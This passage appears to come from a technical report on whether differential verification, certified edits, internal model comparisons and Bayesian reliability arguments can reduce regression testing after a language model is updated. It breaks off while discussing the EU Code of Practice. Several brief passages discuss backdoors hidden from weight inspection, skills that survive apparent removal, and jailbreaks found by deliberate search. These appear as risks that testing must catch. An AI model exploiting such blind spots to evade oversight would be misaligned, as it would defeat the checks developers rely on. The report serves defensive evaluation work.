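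Neither definition implies the other. If two answers score 2.00 and 1.99 before an update and 1.99 and 2.00 after it, each score has moved by only 0.01, but the model's answer has changed. If an update doubles every score, the outputs move a long way but no answer changes. The predecessor's margin, the lead of its top score over the next, connects the two definitions. When every score moves by less than ε, the gap between any two scores changes by less than 2ε, so the answer stays the same if the margin was at least 2ε.

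Both definitions also count an improvement as a violation. Developers usually fine-tune a model to change some of its behaviour, so they would have to choose a region that excludes the intended changes. That is feasible for a controller with five numerical inputs, but much harder for a model that reads text.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. Running both models on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it. But in the worst case, every known method for proving that no counterexample exists takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

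### Following the difference through the layers

Suppose one unit of a network multiplies its input by a weight of 1.00, and an update changes the weight to 1.01. If the input always lies between 0 and 2, the unit's output changes by at most 0.01 × 2, or 0.02. The next layer multiplies that output by 3 to produce a score, so the score changes by at most 0.06. If the model refuses a request whenever the score exceeds a threshold, the update can't change the decision on any request that originally scored more than 0.06 from the threshold. The developer needs to retest only the other requests.

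A verifier that examined each network separately would produce much wider bounds. The unit's output lies between 0 and 2 before the update and between 0 and 2.02 after it. Subtracting one range from the other gives a difference between −2 and 2.02, because the subtraction leaves out the fact that both versions received the same input. Multiplying by 3 gives −6 to 6.06, about 200 times as wide as the true range of 0 to 0.06.

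Differential verification avoids this loss by tracking the difference itself. Take a connection whose weight was w and is now w′, and which receives the activation x in the predecessor and x′ in the modified model. The difference it passes on is

w′x′ − wx = w(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x′

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that arises at this connection. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) presents a tool that bounds both terms from the first layer to the last.

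Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU, a step that turns negative numbers into zero. If a neuron's input stays positive in both versions, the difference between them passes through the ReLU unchanged, and if it stays negative in both, the difference disappears. If the sign varies within the region, the tool must cover several cases at once, which often loosens the bound. When the final bound exceeds the tolerance, ReluDiff tries some sample inputs to look for a real violation. If it finds none, it splits the region and repeats the analysis on each part, where fewer neurons' inputs change sign.

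Paulsen and colleagues tested whether two existing verifiers could prove that a network was equivalent to an identical copy. One could not, and the other timed out after several hours. ReluDiff did so in less than a second. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the tracked difference starts at zero and stays there because the weights are equal.

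*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) made the method more precise. Its example is a network with two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2, and two hidden layers of two neurons each. A developer rounds the network's weights to whole numbers.

| Method | Bound on the change in output |
|---|---|
| Bounding each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, with tighter bounds at each ReLU | −1.97 to 1.42 |
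| NeuroDiff, also with extra variables that let errors cancel | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Greater depth can still make the bound useless. In the earlier example, where a weight moved from 1.00 to 1.01, replacing the single multiplication by 3 with ten layers that can each triple a difference in the worst case raises the bound to 0.02 × 3¹⁰, or about 1,181. No realistic decision has a margin that large, so the bound gives no reason to skip any test. The real change may be tiny, because reaching the bound would require all ten layers to triple the same difference, but the calculation can't show that it is.

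### What difference bounds have proved

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 small networks by cutting the precision of their weights from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while the other two tools each proved at most 413.

Forty-five of the networks belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. Each has 300 hidden neurons and gives five possible actions a score between −0.5 and 0.5. ReluDiff proved that no score moved by as much as 0.05 in 123 of 142 cases. In those regions, the advice can't have changed wherever the best action led by at least 0.1. A developer who had stored the predecessor's scores could identify these test inputs without running the modified network and safely skip them. This closely resembles safe test selection in ordinary software.

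ReluDiff quickly reached its limits on networks that recognise handwritten digits. When every pixel could vary by three shades of grey, it proved all 100 cases on networks with 300 and 1,024 hidden neurons, but only 22 of 100 on a network with 4,096. The scores typically ran from −10 to 10, and the proof allowed each to move by up to 1, so it guarantees the same answer only when the top score led by at least 2. The modification tested, halving the precision from 32 bits, was also much milder than fine-tuning or 4-bit quantisation.

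That largest network has about four million weights. A language model with seven billion has about 1,800 times as many, and its attention and normalisation steps are harder to bound than a ReLU. Later work has made proofs faster without closing this gap. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff is up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff, but they tested it on small networks for similar tasks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts difference tracking to the related question of whether one network treats two similar inputs similarly. Its 817 problems still come from aircraft control, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. Even for proofs about a single network, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

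Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference doesn't help to prove that decisions stay the same. The predecessor's top score may be barely ahead of the next, so a bound that allows even small changes in the scores also allows a different answer. They therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the modified model to agree with its predecessor only where the predecessor's confidence is at least δ. At 90% confidence, the top score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Proving that each score changes by just under 1.1 at most then rules out a different answer.

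Researchers tried this on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, after pruning, which removes some of a network's connections to make it faster. Their tool proved unchanged behaviour in 77 cases over fairly wide input regions, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. Some of the guarantees were very narrow, and for three networks they covered only predictions made with confidence above 99.99999%. The researchers warn that larger weight differences may reduce their method's advantage, which would make it less suitable for major updates.

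A guarantee of this kind would not cover low-confidence answers, so the developer would still have to test those. Sheng and Lu found that, on multiple-choice questions, these answers were generally the most likely to change.

### Reusing the predecessor's proof

A developer may only need the two versions to share some property, such as classifying every slightly altered copy of a picture correctly, rather than to agree. If there is already a proof that the earlier version has that property, proof transfer uses it to prove that the modified network does too, with less work than starting from scratch.

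Many verifiers use branch and bound. They try to prove the property for the whole problem, and if that fails, they split the problem into two cases and repeat the process until every case is proved. The splits form a tree whose end points are the proved cases. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare and colleagues (2023) verify an updated network by starting from a modified version of the original network's tree. They choose new splits based on which ones helped before.

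Suppose the predecessor's proof ended in five successful cases. Reaching them took four failed attempts, one for each split, so the verifier did nine calculations. For the modified network, it can reuse the old tree and start with those five cases. If four still succeed, only the fifth needs further splitting.

Unlike the other methods discussed so far, this one uses the similarity of two versions only to save time, not as evidence. The verifier checks each case again with the new weights, so the proof is as strong as one made from scratch. If the update changed more than the developer expected, the old tree saves little time, but it can't lead to a false conclusion. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which reuses old proofs case by case, also predicts that the saving will depend on the size of the modification. *Efficient Neural Network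 Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the approach as one for networks with the same architecture and similar weights, which rules out distillation into a smaller model and many new releases.

### Proving what an edit removed and what it kept

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) uses proofs to check edits meant to remove one skill from a network and keep another. The edits switch off neurons, set single weights to zero, or steer the network with a fixed vector. The network gives each skill a score, and a skill is active when its score is above zero. A removal certificate proves that the score of the skill to be removed is zero or less for every input in a region where that skill used to be active. A preservation certificate proves that the score of the skill to be kept stays on the correct side of zero throughout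 that skill's own regions.

To prove a claim about a simple network's behaviour, researchers can give its exact weights to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The solver searches for an input that violates the claim, and if there is none, the claim holds. SMT solvers can't handle the exponentials and divisions in a standard transformer, so for transformers researchers use bound propagation, which calculates guaranteed limits on the output. This method never proves a false claim, but it can fail to prove a true one.

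They also measured how far each input number could move before a claim failed. The table gives these distances for three of their networks.

| Network | Method | Removal of skill A holds to | Preservation of skill B holds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden neurons | solver | at least 0.6 | 0.0996, as before the edit |
| Simplified transformer, 8 numbers per token | solver | 0.0156 | 0.0125, down from 0.0344 |
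| Standard two-layer transformer, 64 numbers per token | bound propagation | at least 0.0091 | at least 0.0079 and 0.0098 (two claims) |

In the simplified transformer, skill B still worked on every possible input after the edit, so a behavioural test would have found no loss. But the distance at which skill B could fail had shrunk by almost two thirds. Steering did worse on this network because no steering strength both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

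### Why a finite list of tests can't certify removal

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify that a skill is gone. For any finite list of test inputs, they construct a network with two skills, A and B, and an edit that provably preserves B. After the edit, every test shows A to be absent, but A is still active in part of the region. That part can be arbitrarily small.

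Suppose the tests use the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The construction uses a gap between two tests, say from 0.5 to 0.6, and adds three neurons whose combined contribution to skill A's score is

100 × [ReLU(x − 0.51) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.59)]

This sum is zero up to 0.51, rises to 4 at 0.55, falls back to zero at 0.59 and stays there. The network also subtracts 2 from the score. Once the edit has switched off the main mechanism for skill A, the score is −2 at all eleven test inputs but positive between 0.53 and 0.57. With the signs reversed, the same peak could make a wanted skill fail only between two test inputs, so the tests would miss the regression.

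Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help. If a tester correctly approves an edit that removed the skill, adding a peak between the inputs they tried leaves the network's answers to those inputs unchanged. A tester who follows fixed rules would then choose the same inputs again and have to approve the altered network too.

To demonstrate the theorem, the researchers built a two-input network and edited it. Skill A appeared to be gone at all 40,401 points of a test grid and on 300 random inputs, and the solver proved that skill B had survived. The solver then found an input on which skill A was still active. It lay in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

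Ordinary training also produced such cases, though rarely. The researchers found none among networks with two or three inputs, and three among 160 networks with four or five. All three had passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the checks on skill B. Two million further random inputs never hit the surviving regions, so at 95% confidence those regions occupy less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

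A fault that small would hardly matter for most regressions, because users would almost never encounter it. It matters much more when people search for it, as they do with jailbreaks. The theorem also doesn't cover testing with randomly chosen inputs, which can't prove removal either but can put a probable upper limit on the size of any surviving region. This theorem concerns the edited model as it stands, whereas Bakman and colleagues' theorem concerns what a model may do after a future update.

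Methods that examine the weights, including the solver, are also exempt. But comparing activations on the same tests would not be enough. Suppose the predecessor already contained the three extra neurons, and an update changed only the weights connecting them to the score, from 0, 0 and 0 to 100, −200 and 100. The neurons' activations would be identical in both versions on every input, and the scores would agree on all eleven tests. Subtracting the weights would show that something had changed, but only reasoning about the whole region would show which inputs it affected. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some kinds of model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the weights.

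### What these certificates leave out

The networks are very small. The solver needed 230 seconds for one claim about a simplified transformer that reads six tokens and has a single attention head. Increasing the transformer's width from 8 to 12 pushed the solver past its 300-second limit. Bound propagation handled about nine times as many dimensions of input noise, but left wide gaps. On the standard transformer, it proved removal up to a distance of 0.0091, while the closest successful attack was at 0.03, so the true limit lies between the two.

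These distances also describe small numerical changes to a token's internal representation. In the standard transformer, even the smallest swap of one token for another moves that representation about 324 times as far as the certified distance, so the certificate doesn't cover a prompt with one word changed.

A more basic requirement is an exact definition of the skill. These experiments used skills that have one, such as recognising that a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, or adding two numbers in modular arithmetic. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful capabilities have no such definition, because people disagree about whether a given answer counts as harmful. Many regression tests have a similar problem. For example, a developer cannot state exactly what makes a summary good. A preservation certificate also covers only the skill it was proved for, so showing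 that an edit harmed nothing else would require a definition and a proof for every other skill.

### Certificates that promise less

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) can handle a much larger model because it proves less. It replaces each block of a transformer with a structured approximation and records how far the two differ. A theorem whose proof a computer can check combines these differences into a limit on the whole model's error, provided no block amplifies differences by more than a known factor. On TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the assembled approximation predicted a set of difficult prompts almost exactly as well as the original.

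The theorem is general, but the errors used to apply it to TinyLlama were measured. Uddin and colleagues point out that the certificate covers a finite set of prompts and limits how far the outputs move, but doesn't establish what the model does. Like any distance measure, it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For a developer deciding what to retest, the certificate is closer to a careful comparison of outputs than to a proof of unchanged behaviour.

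Compact proofs guarantee a minimum level of accuracy for a single model. The simplest way to prove such a minimum is to run the model on every possible input, which is feasible only for toy tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can instead turn an explanation of how the model works into a program that calculates a worst-case accuracy from its weights. A more faithful explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy with less computation. In principle, a developer could run the same program on a modified model's weights. If the old explanation no longer fitted, the guaranteed accuracy would be lower, but the guarantee would still be valid.

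Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried the method on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Their main obstacle was the small errors that remain when an explanation doesn't fully match the model. If 100 such errors can each shift a score by 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, although errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. Even a strict guarantee of accuracy would only cap the number of regressions. A modified model proved to be at least 95% accurate could still get up to 5% of all items wrong, and its predecessor might have answered all of those correctly.

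## How much testing could a clean internal comparison save?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model's behaviour is unchanged after an update, so a developer who wants to test less has to rely on probabilities. A clean internal comparison and a run of passed tests are both evidence that the update did no harm, so the developer can ask how many passed tests provide as much evidence as one clean comparison. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited. Their inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real comparison method.

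### What a run of clean tests shows

If a developer draws n prompts at random from a model's normal use and sees no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 900 prompts and no failures, the limit is 1 in 300. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 prompts takes about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

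These numbers are a familiar obstacle in safety engineering. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent and represent real use. Benchmark questions rarely represent real use, and a developer learns little more from a hundred rewordings of one question than from the question itself. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) questions the need for the independence assumption, but a suite that leaves out a kind of request still provides no evidence about how the model handles it.

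### Converting a clean comparison into tests

Take 1,000 updates, of which 10% make a harmful change. The internal check has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Check raises an alarm | Check is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless updates | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

After a clean result, the chance that an update is harmful is 20/830, or 2.4%, down from 10%.

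Harmful updates produce a clean comparison 20% of the time and harmless ones 90%, a ratio of 0.22. If the harm shows once in 1,000 prompts, a harmful update passes n random tests with probability 0.999ⁿ, while a harmless one always passes. That probability falls to 0.22 when n is about 1,500, so one clean comparison lowers the odds of harm as much as about 1,500 clean tests. The prior chance of 10% doesn't affect this number.

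The comparison is worth only about 150 tests if the harm appears once in 100 prompts, and about 150,000 if it appears once in 100,000. The comparison is equally informative in all three cases, but each test is less informative when the harm is rarer, because a random prompt is less likely to reveal it.

Xu and Wu found that every update they tested broke some items, so the chance of any regression is close to 100%. The 10% chance that an update is harmful therefore has to refer to a specific harm, such as noticeably weaker refusals. A developer could estimate that chance from earlier updates. For regressions that affect 5% of prompts, about the rate Xu and Wu measured, a clean comparison replaces only about 30 tests.

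A 2.4% risk also adds up over repeated updates. A developer who released 50 such updates in a year, each with a clean comparison and no tests, would have a 70% chance of releasing at least one harmful change.

### Rare changes and shared blind spots

The 150,000-test figure assumes that the check catches 80% of changes that appear once in 100,000 prompts. There is little reason to expect that, since crosscoders and averaged activation differences both tend to miss rare changes. If the check caught only 20% of them, a clean result would lower the chance of harm only from 10% to 9%. About 12,000 random tests without a failure would lower it by the same amount, because random tests rarely reveal a fault that rare.

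The conversion also assumes that the check and the tests miss different changes. Suppose the check catches 80 of the 100 harmful updates, an overall sensitivity of 80%. The 80 it catches show up on one prompt in 100, but the 20 it misses show up on only one in 100,000.

The developer first runs 500 tests, and all pass. That leaves a 2.2% chance of harm, almost all of it from the rare kind. A clean comparison then raises the chance slightly, to 2.4%, because every remaining rare change gets a clean result and only 90% of harmless updates do. If the comparison's misses were unrelated to the tests' misses, a clean result would instead reduce the chance to 0.5%.

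An internal comparison and a test suite can both miss the same change. Engineers face a similar problem when they build two versions of a safety program and hope that the versions won't fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call it unrealistic to assume that such versions fail independently. An internal comparison is especially likely to miss the same changes as the test suite if it uses the suite's own prompts. Using different text would help, but the developer would still have to measure how often both methods miss the same change.

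### Calibrating the check

If a check finds all ten of ten planted changes, we can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity is at least 74%, because a check with a sensitivity of 74% would find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it finds eight of the ten, its observed detection rate is the 80% used above, but we can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity is at least 49%.

| Sensitivity | Planted changes to find without a miss, at 95% confidence | Chance of harm after a clean result | Worth in tests, if harm shows once in 1,000 prompts |
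|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5.8% | 590 |
| 80% | 14 | 2.4% | 1,500 |
| 95% | 59 | 0.6% | 2,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 0.1% | 4,500 |

To support a claim of 90% sensitivity, a developer needs 29 detections out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if there is one miss.

The planted changes also have to be independent trials. Delta-Crosscoder found the planted trait in all ten model organisms, but they came from four families. If each family counts as one trial, the result supports a sensitivity of at least 47%. No diffing study has measured sensitivity to unplanned regressions, so I would treat any claimed number of saved tests as a guess.

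The developer also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, using harmless updates, although it matters less to the value of a clean result. Raising the rate from 10% to 50% would reduce that value from about 1,500 tests to about 920. It would have a larger effect on how often the developer gets a clean result, reducing that from 83% of updates to 47%.

### Replacing a system with one believed to be better

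Reliability researchers have studied a very similar question for software in nuclear plants and railways, where an operator replaces a proven system with one that should be at least as good. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how much testing this belief about the new system can save. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The conservative calculation finds the worst failure rate consistent with the stated beliefs and the test results.

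Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The assessor hasn't specified how often the new system would fail if it is worse, so the method assumes it would fail every time. The new system's expected failure rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%.

A few tests rule out anything that bad. In a similar example, where the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, ten failure-free tests reduce the worst-case estimate from 11% to 0.5%, and a thousand reduce it to 0.104%. But no number of further tests can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with the old system failing exactly once in 1,000 demands and the new one being no better.

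The floor is lower if the assessor can describe the old system's reliability in more detail. The next table uses an example from the same paper, in which the old system's possible failure rates average about 1 in 1,000. The last column shows how many clean tests an assessor who knew nothing about the old system would need to support the same rate at 99% confidence. The results for 100,000 tests in that column come from the paper, and the two for 10,000 tests were calculated with its formula.

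| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Clean tests run | Worst-case expected failure rate | Clean tests needed without the old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 19,400 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 in 8,800 | 40,400 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 in 7,200 | 33,400 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 175,000 |

With 90% confidence, knowledge of the old system saves about half the tests at first. For a stricter target, using that knowledge more than doubles the number of tests needed, because the estimate is approaching a floor of about 1 in 11,700, below which it cannot fall. With certainty there is no floor, and the developer needs just over half as many tests.

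Even that saving depends on which figures are compared. The third column is an expected rate, while the fourth is based on a 99% confidence limit, so they don't measure quite the same thing. At the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, the 175,000 falls to about 114,000, and most of the saving disappears. Littlewood and colleagues say they chose their numbers arbitrarily and know of no real case in which anyone had put a figure on this kind of confidence.

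They also warn against the shortcut of assuming that the new system has the old one's distribution of failure rates and then updating it with new tests. This is too optimistic even when the new system is certainly no worse. If the new system has improved from very unreliable to moderately unreliable, its remaining faults are harder to rule out, because a very unreliable system soon fails a test while a moderately unreliable one can pass thousands.

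### When a good record helps

In a follow-up paper, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) examined how much a predecessor's failure-free record can support confidence in a new version. They object to the rule in IEC 61508 that past operation counts only for an identical system in identical conditions. They argue that a small change seldom ruins reliability, so the old record should count as some evidence.

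One of their examples is a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The company is 90% confident that the car meets its design goal of at most one fatal event in ten billion miles. It wants 95% confidence that the rate in the second city is below one in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. If the car had no earlier record, reaching that confidence would take 75.5 million miles without a fatality.

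Experience in the first city helps only within a certain range. With few miles there, the worst-case calculation requires more than 75.5 million miles in the second city, even if the company is 95% confident that conditions are no harsher. More experience lowers the requirement, in some cases to zero. With far more, the requirement rises again without limit, because nothing the company has stated rules out a car that is superb in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find that possibility absurd, but they say the assessor must then provide the evidence that excludes it. In this example, 80% confidence that conditions were no harsher made no difference, because it had to exceed the company's 90% confidence in the design goal.

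The strength of a "no worse" claim also depends on how the engineers made the change. If they add an independent safety monitor that can only prevent failures, the new system should fail only where the old one did. A filter that blocks some of a model's outputs comes close to this for harmful answers, though it can also block good ones. Fine-tuning, however, can cause negative flips, where the model fails on inputs it used to handle correctly, so an internal comparison would have to provide confidence that these are rare.

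### Carrying over a safety argument

A test suite is usually one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Retraining can invalidate the case, because even a small change in the training data may affect the model unpredictably. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) at the University of York say that current practice would require a full reassessment. They propose redoing only some parts of the case and keeping the rest.

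The proposed process begins when the developer writes the original safety case, identifies the assumptions it relies on and builds monitors for them. The case for a speech recogniser trained on adults, for example, needs a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to improve the model, people assess which parts of the case the change affects and choose a retraining method that affects as few as possible. The process is based on transfer learning, in which a developer freezes most of a network's layers and retrains the rest. If the new training data adds one category of object, the developer would have to justify the new labels but perhaps not the old data or the frozen layers.

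A clean internal comparison would more readily save work on data and documentation than on behavioural tests. A frozen layer computes the same function as before, but its outputs feed into retrained layers, so the old test results for the whole network are no longer valid. Picardi and colleagues rely on human judgement to assess the impact of a change, and say they do not yet have a strategy for redoing only part of the assurance for models that learn incrementally. An internal comparison could inform that judgement if somebody had calibrated it.

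Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes to automate the transfer. Each safety claim becomes a machine-readable record that includes a measurement, its conditions and a digital fingerprint of the model tested. A record could describe a property such as "absence of deceptive circuits". When a developer transforms the model, a rule calculates what happens to the claim. The rules may also replace one claim with another. For example, a developer may start with a claim that a dataset is free of personal information. For a model trained on data, the claim becomes a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract training data, because it may have memorised some of it.

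Someone has to run tests on the new model to measure that score. A rule that carried a refusal score over unchanged after fine-tuning would need evidence that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't affect refusals. Zhao has built a prototype and tried it on one document-retrieval system, where it blocked releases that broke a predefined policy.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Random testing is least useful for rare failures, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate their probability from a model's internals. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two approaches on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They tried to estimate how often each model would output particular single tokens, whose true rates ranged from once in 100,000 to once in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running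 each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce the token even once in most cases.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for this by weighting each sample. Suppose an output appears only after inputs that normally occur once in a million, and the new distribution produces them once in 100. Each occurrence then counts as 1/10,000. Ten occurrences in 1,000 samples give an estimate of 10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton found a suitable distribution using gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the output's score.

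Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without having to find an input that causes it. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The better of the two versions splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

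Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. So far, then, internals have helped most by directing a search for inputs that cause the failure. Extrapolation could still be valuable where that search is hopeless, as with a backdoor whose trigger nobody can guess. But the experiments covered only single tokens and artificial inputs whose tokens were chosen independently, which are very different from conversations.

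The latest result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), removes sampling altogether by working from the weights alone. It applies only to MLPs, a much simpler kind of network with plain layers and no attention. The method first describes the inputs by the average of each number, how the numbers vary together, and further terms for how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes this description and reads the average output from the description at the last layer.

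On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. A developer with such a tool could calculate a failure's probability in both versions and compare the results without running a prompt.

However, the networks in this study were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that the method may not capture, and the accuracy guarantees apply to wide networks of fixed depth. The inputs also need an exact mathematical description, which real users' prompts don't have. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to generate the inputs, and having another model judge whether a failure such as "writes buggy code" has occurred. Nobody has combined these ideas in a working test for a language model. Unlike a certificate,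 such an estimate would come with no guarantee, so the developer would have to check it against failures common enough to count directly.

### Skipping, reordering or sampling fewer tests

A developer could use a calibrated check in several ways. The next table shows them for the same 1,000 updates, 100 of them harmful, and a suite of 900 random prompts. It assumes that one failure reveals a harmful update, and that the check and the tests miss changes independently.

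| Policy | Prompts run | Harmful updates missed, if harm shows once in 100 prompts | Missed, if once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite for every update | 900,000 | almost none | 41 |
| Skip the suite after a clean comparison | 153,000 | 20 | 53 |
| 153 prompts for every update, no comparison | 153,000 | 21 | 86 |
| 300 prompts after a clean comparison, otherwise the full suite | 402,000 | 1 | 47 |
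| 402 prompts for every update, no comparison | 402,000 | 2 | 67 |

If the harm appears once in 100 prompts, testing every update on 153 random prompts works almost as well as skipping the suite after a clean comparison, and it requires no access to internals and no calibration. The comparison saves more testing if the harm is ten times rarer, but its sensitivity to such rare harm is also harder to establish. Running 300 prompts after a clean comparison is much safer than running none. It catches nearly all of the common faults that the comparison misses, and it lets the developer regularly measure how often the comparison is wrong.

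Reordering the prompts adds no risk if the whole suite still runs before release, but it saves very little. If a harmful update shows its harm on one prompt in 100, a developer who stops at the first failure needs about 100 random prompts on average to expose it. Putting the most suspicious prompts first can save at most those 100 prompts, and only for the 10% of updates that are harmful, which is about 1% of the total. The developer would learn of the problem sooner, which may be reason enough to do it.

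A developer can also use the comparison to choose prompts for a smaller sample. Testing only the prompts the comparison flagged would invalidate the rule of three, because they don't represent normal use. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting the results. If 10% of the suite activates changed latents, the developer could draw half the sample from that part, then count each failure there as 0.2 (10% divided by 50%) and each failure elsewhere as 1.8 (90% divided by 50%). This would concentrate testing where the comparison found changes and still give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate.

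### Which tests to cut first

How much testing to skip depends on what a missed regression would cost. At a 2.4% chance of harm, skipping a $1,000 suite pays off only if a harmful release costs less than about $41,500 on average, assuming the suite would have caught the harm. A slightly worse summary may well cost less than that, but a leak of private data would probably cost more.

The safest tests to drop are those that the update provably can't affect, as in safe test selection for ordinary software, or those inside a region that a certificate covers. Few tests of a language model qualify. The table lists the rest in order, starting with the tests to reduce first. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections. It assumes that the comparison was clean and that the developer had calibrated the check on similar updates.

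| Kind of test | How far to reduce it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated benchmarks that every recent version passes | To a small random sample | They would reveal little in any case |
| Multiple-choice items that the predecessor answered with high confidence | To a random sample | After most updates these flip less often, though the pattern reversed between Llama 2 and Llama 3 |
| Broad ability tests on subjects unrelated to the update | To a few hundred random prompts | Common regressions show quickly, but weight edits have had side effects far from their subject |
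| Mathematics, programming and output format | Slightly, if at all | Regressions are frequent, internal signals predict them unevenly, and scripts can mark the answers |
| Abilities that the update was meant to change | Not at all | The developer expects a difference and needs to know its direction |
| Long tasks with tools | Not at all | Comparing activations on fixed text leaves out the consequences of the model's own choices |
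| Refusals, jailbreaks, privacy and hidden triggers | Not at all; add the comparison to the tests | Failures are rare in normal use, costly, and open to deliberate search |

If the rows were ranked by tests saved, the last would come first, because a clean comparison saves the most tests when the harm is rare. But the comparison's sensitivity to rare changes is the number developers know least about. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. Once somebody finds a jailbreak that works on one prompt in a million, others can copy it, and its rate in random testing is then a poor guide to how often people will use it.

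## What rules and developers accept as grounds for testing less

A calibrated internal comparison might convince a developer that some tests are unnecessary, but the developer of a leading model must also satisfy regulators and follow its own published safety policy. Regulators and companies already accept three grounds for less evaluation: benchmark scores no higher than those of an approved model, no large gain in capability, or a test plan that a regulator approved beforehand. Neither the EU's code of practice nor Anthropic's and OpenAI's triggers for renewed evaluation include a comparison of internals as sufficient grounds.

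### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can voluntarily sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show how they meet these duties, but under its terms, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

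The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires signatories to carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model. They have to consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must assess the model again if something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, for example if further training has materially changed its capabilities. If the change was deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

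A signatory can do less if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

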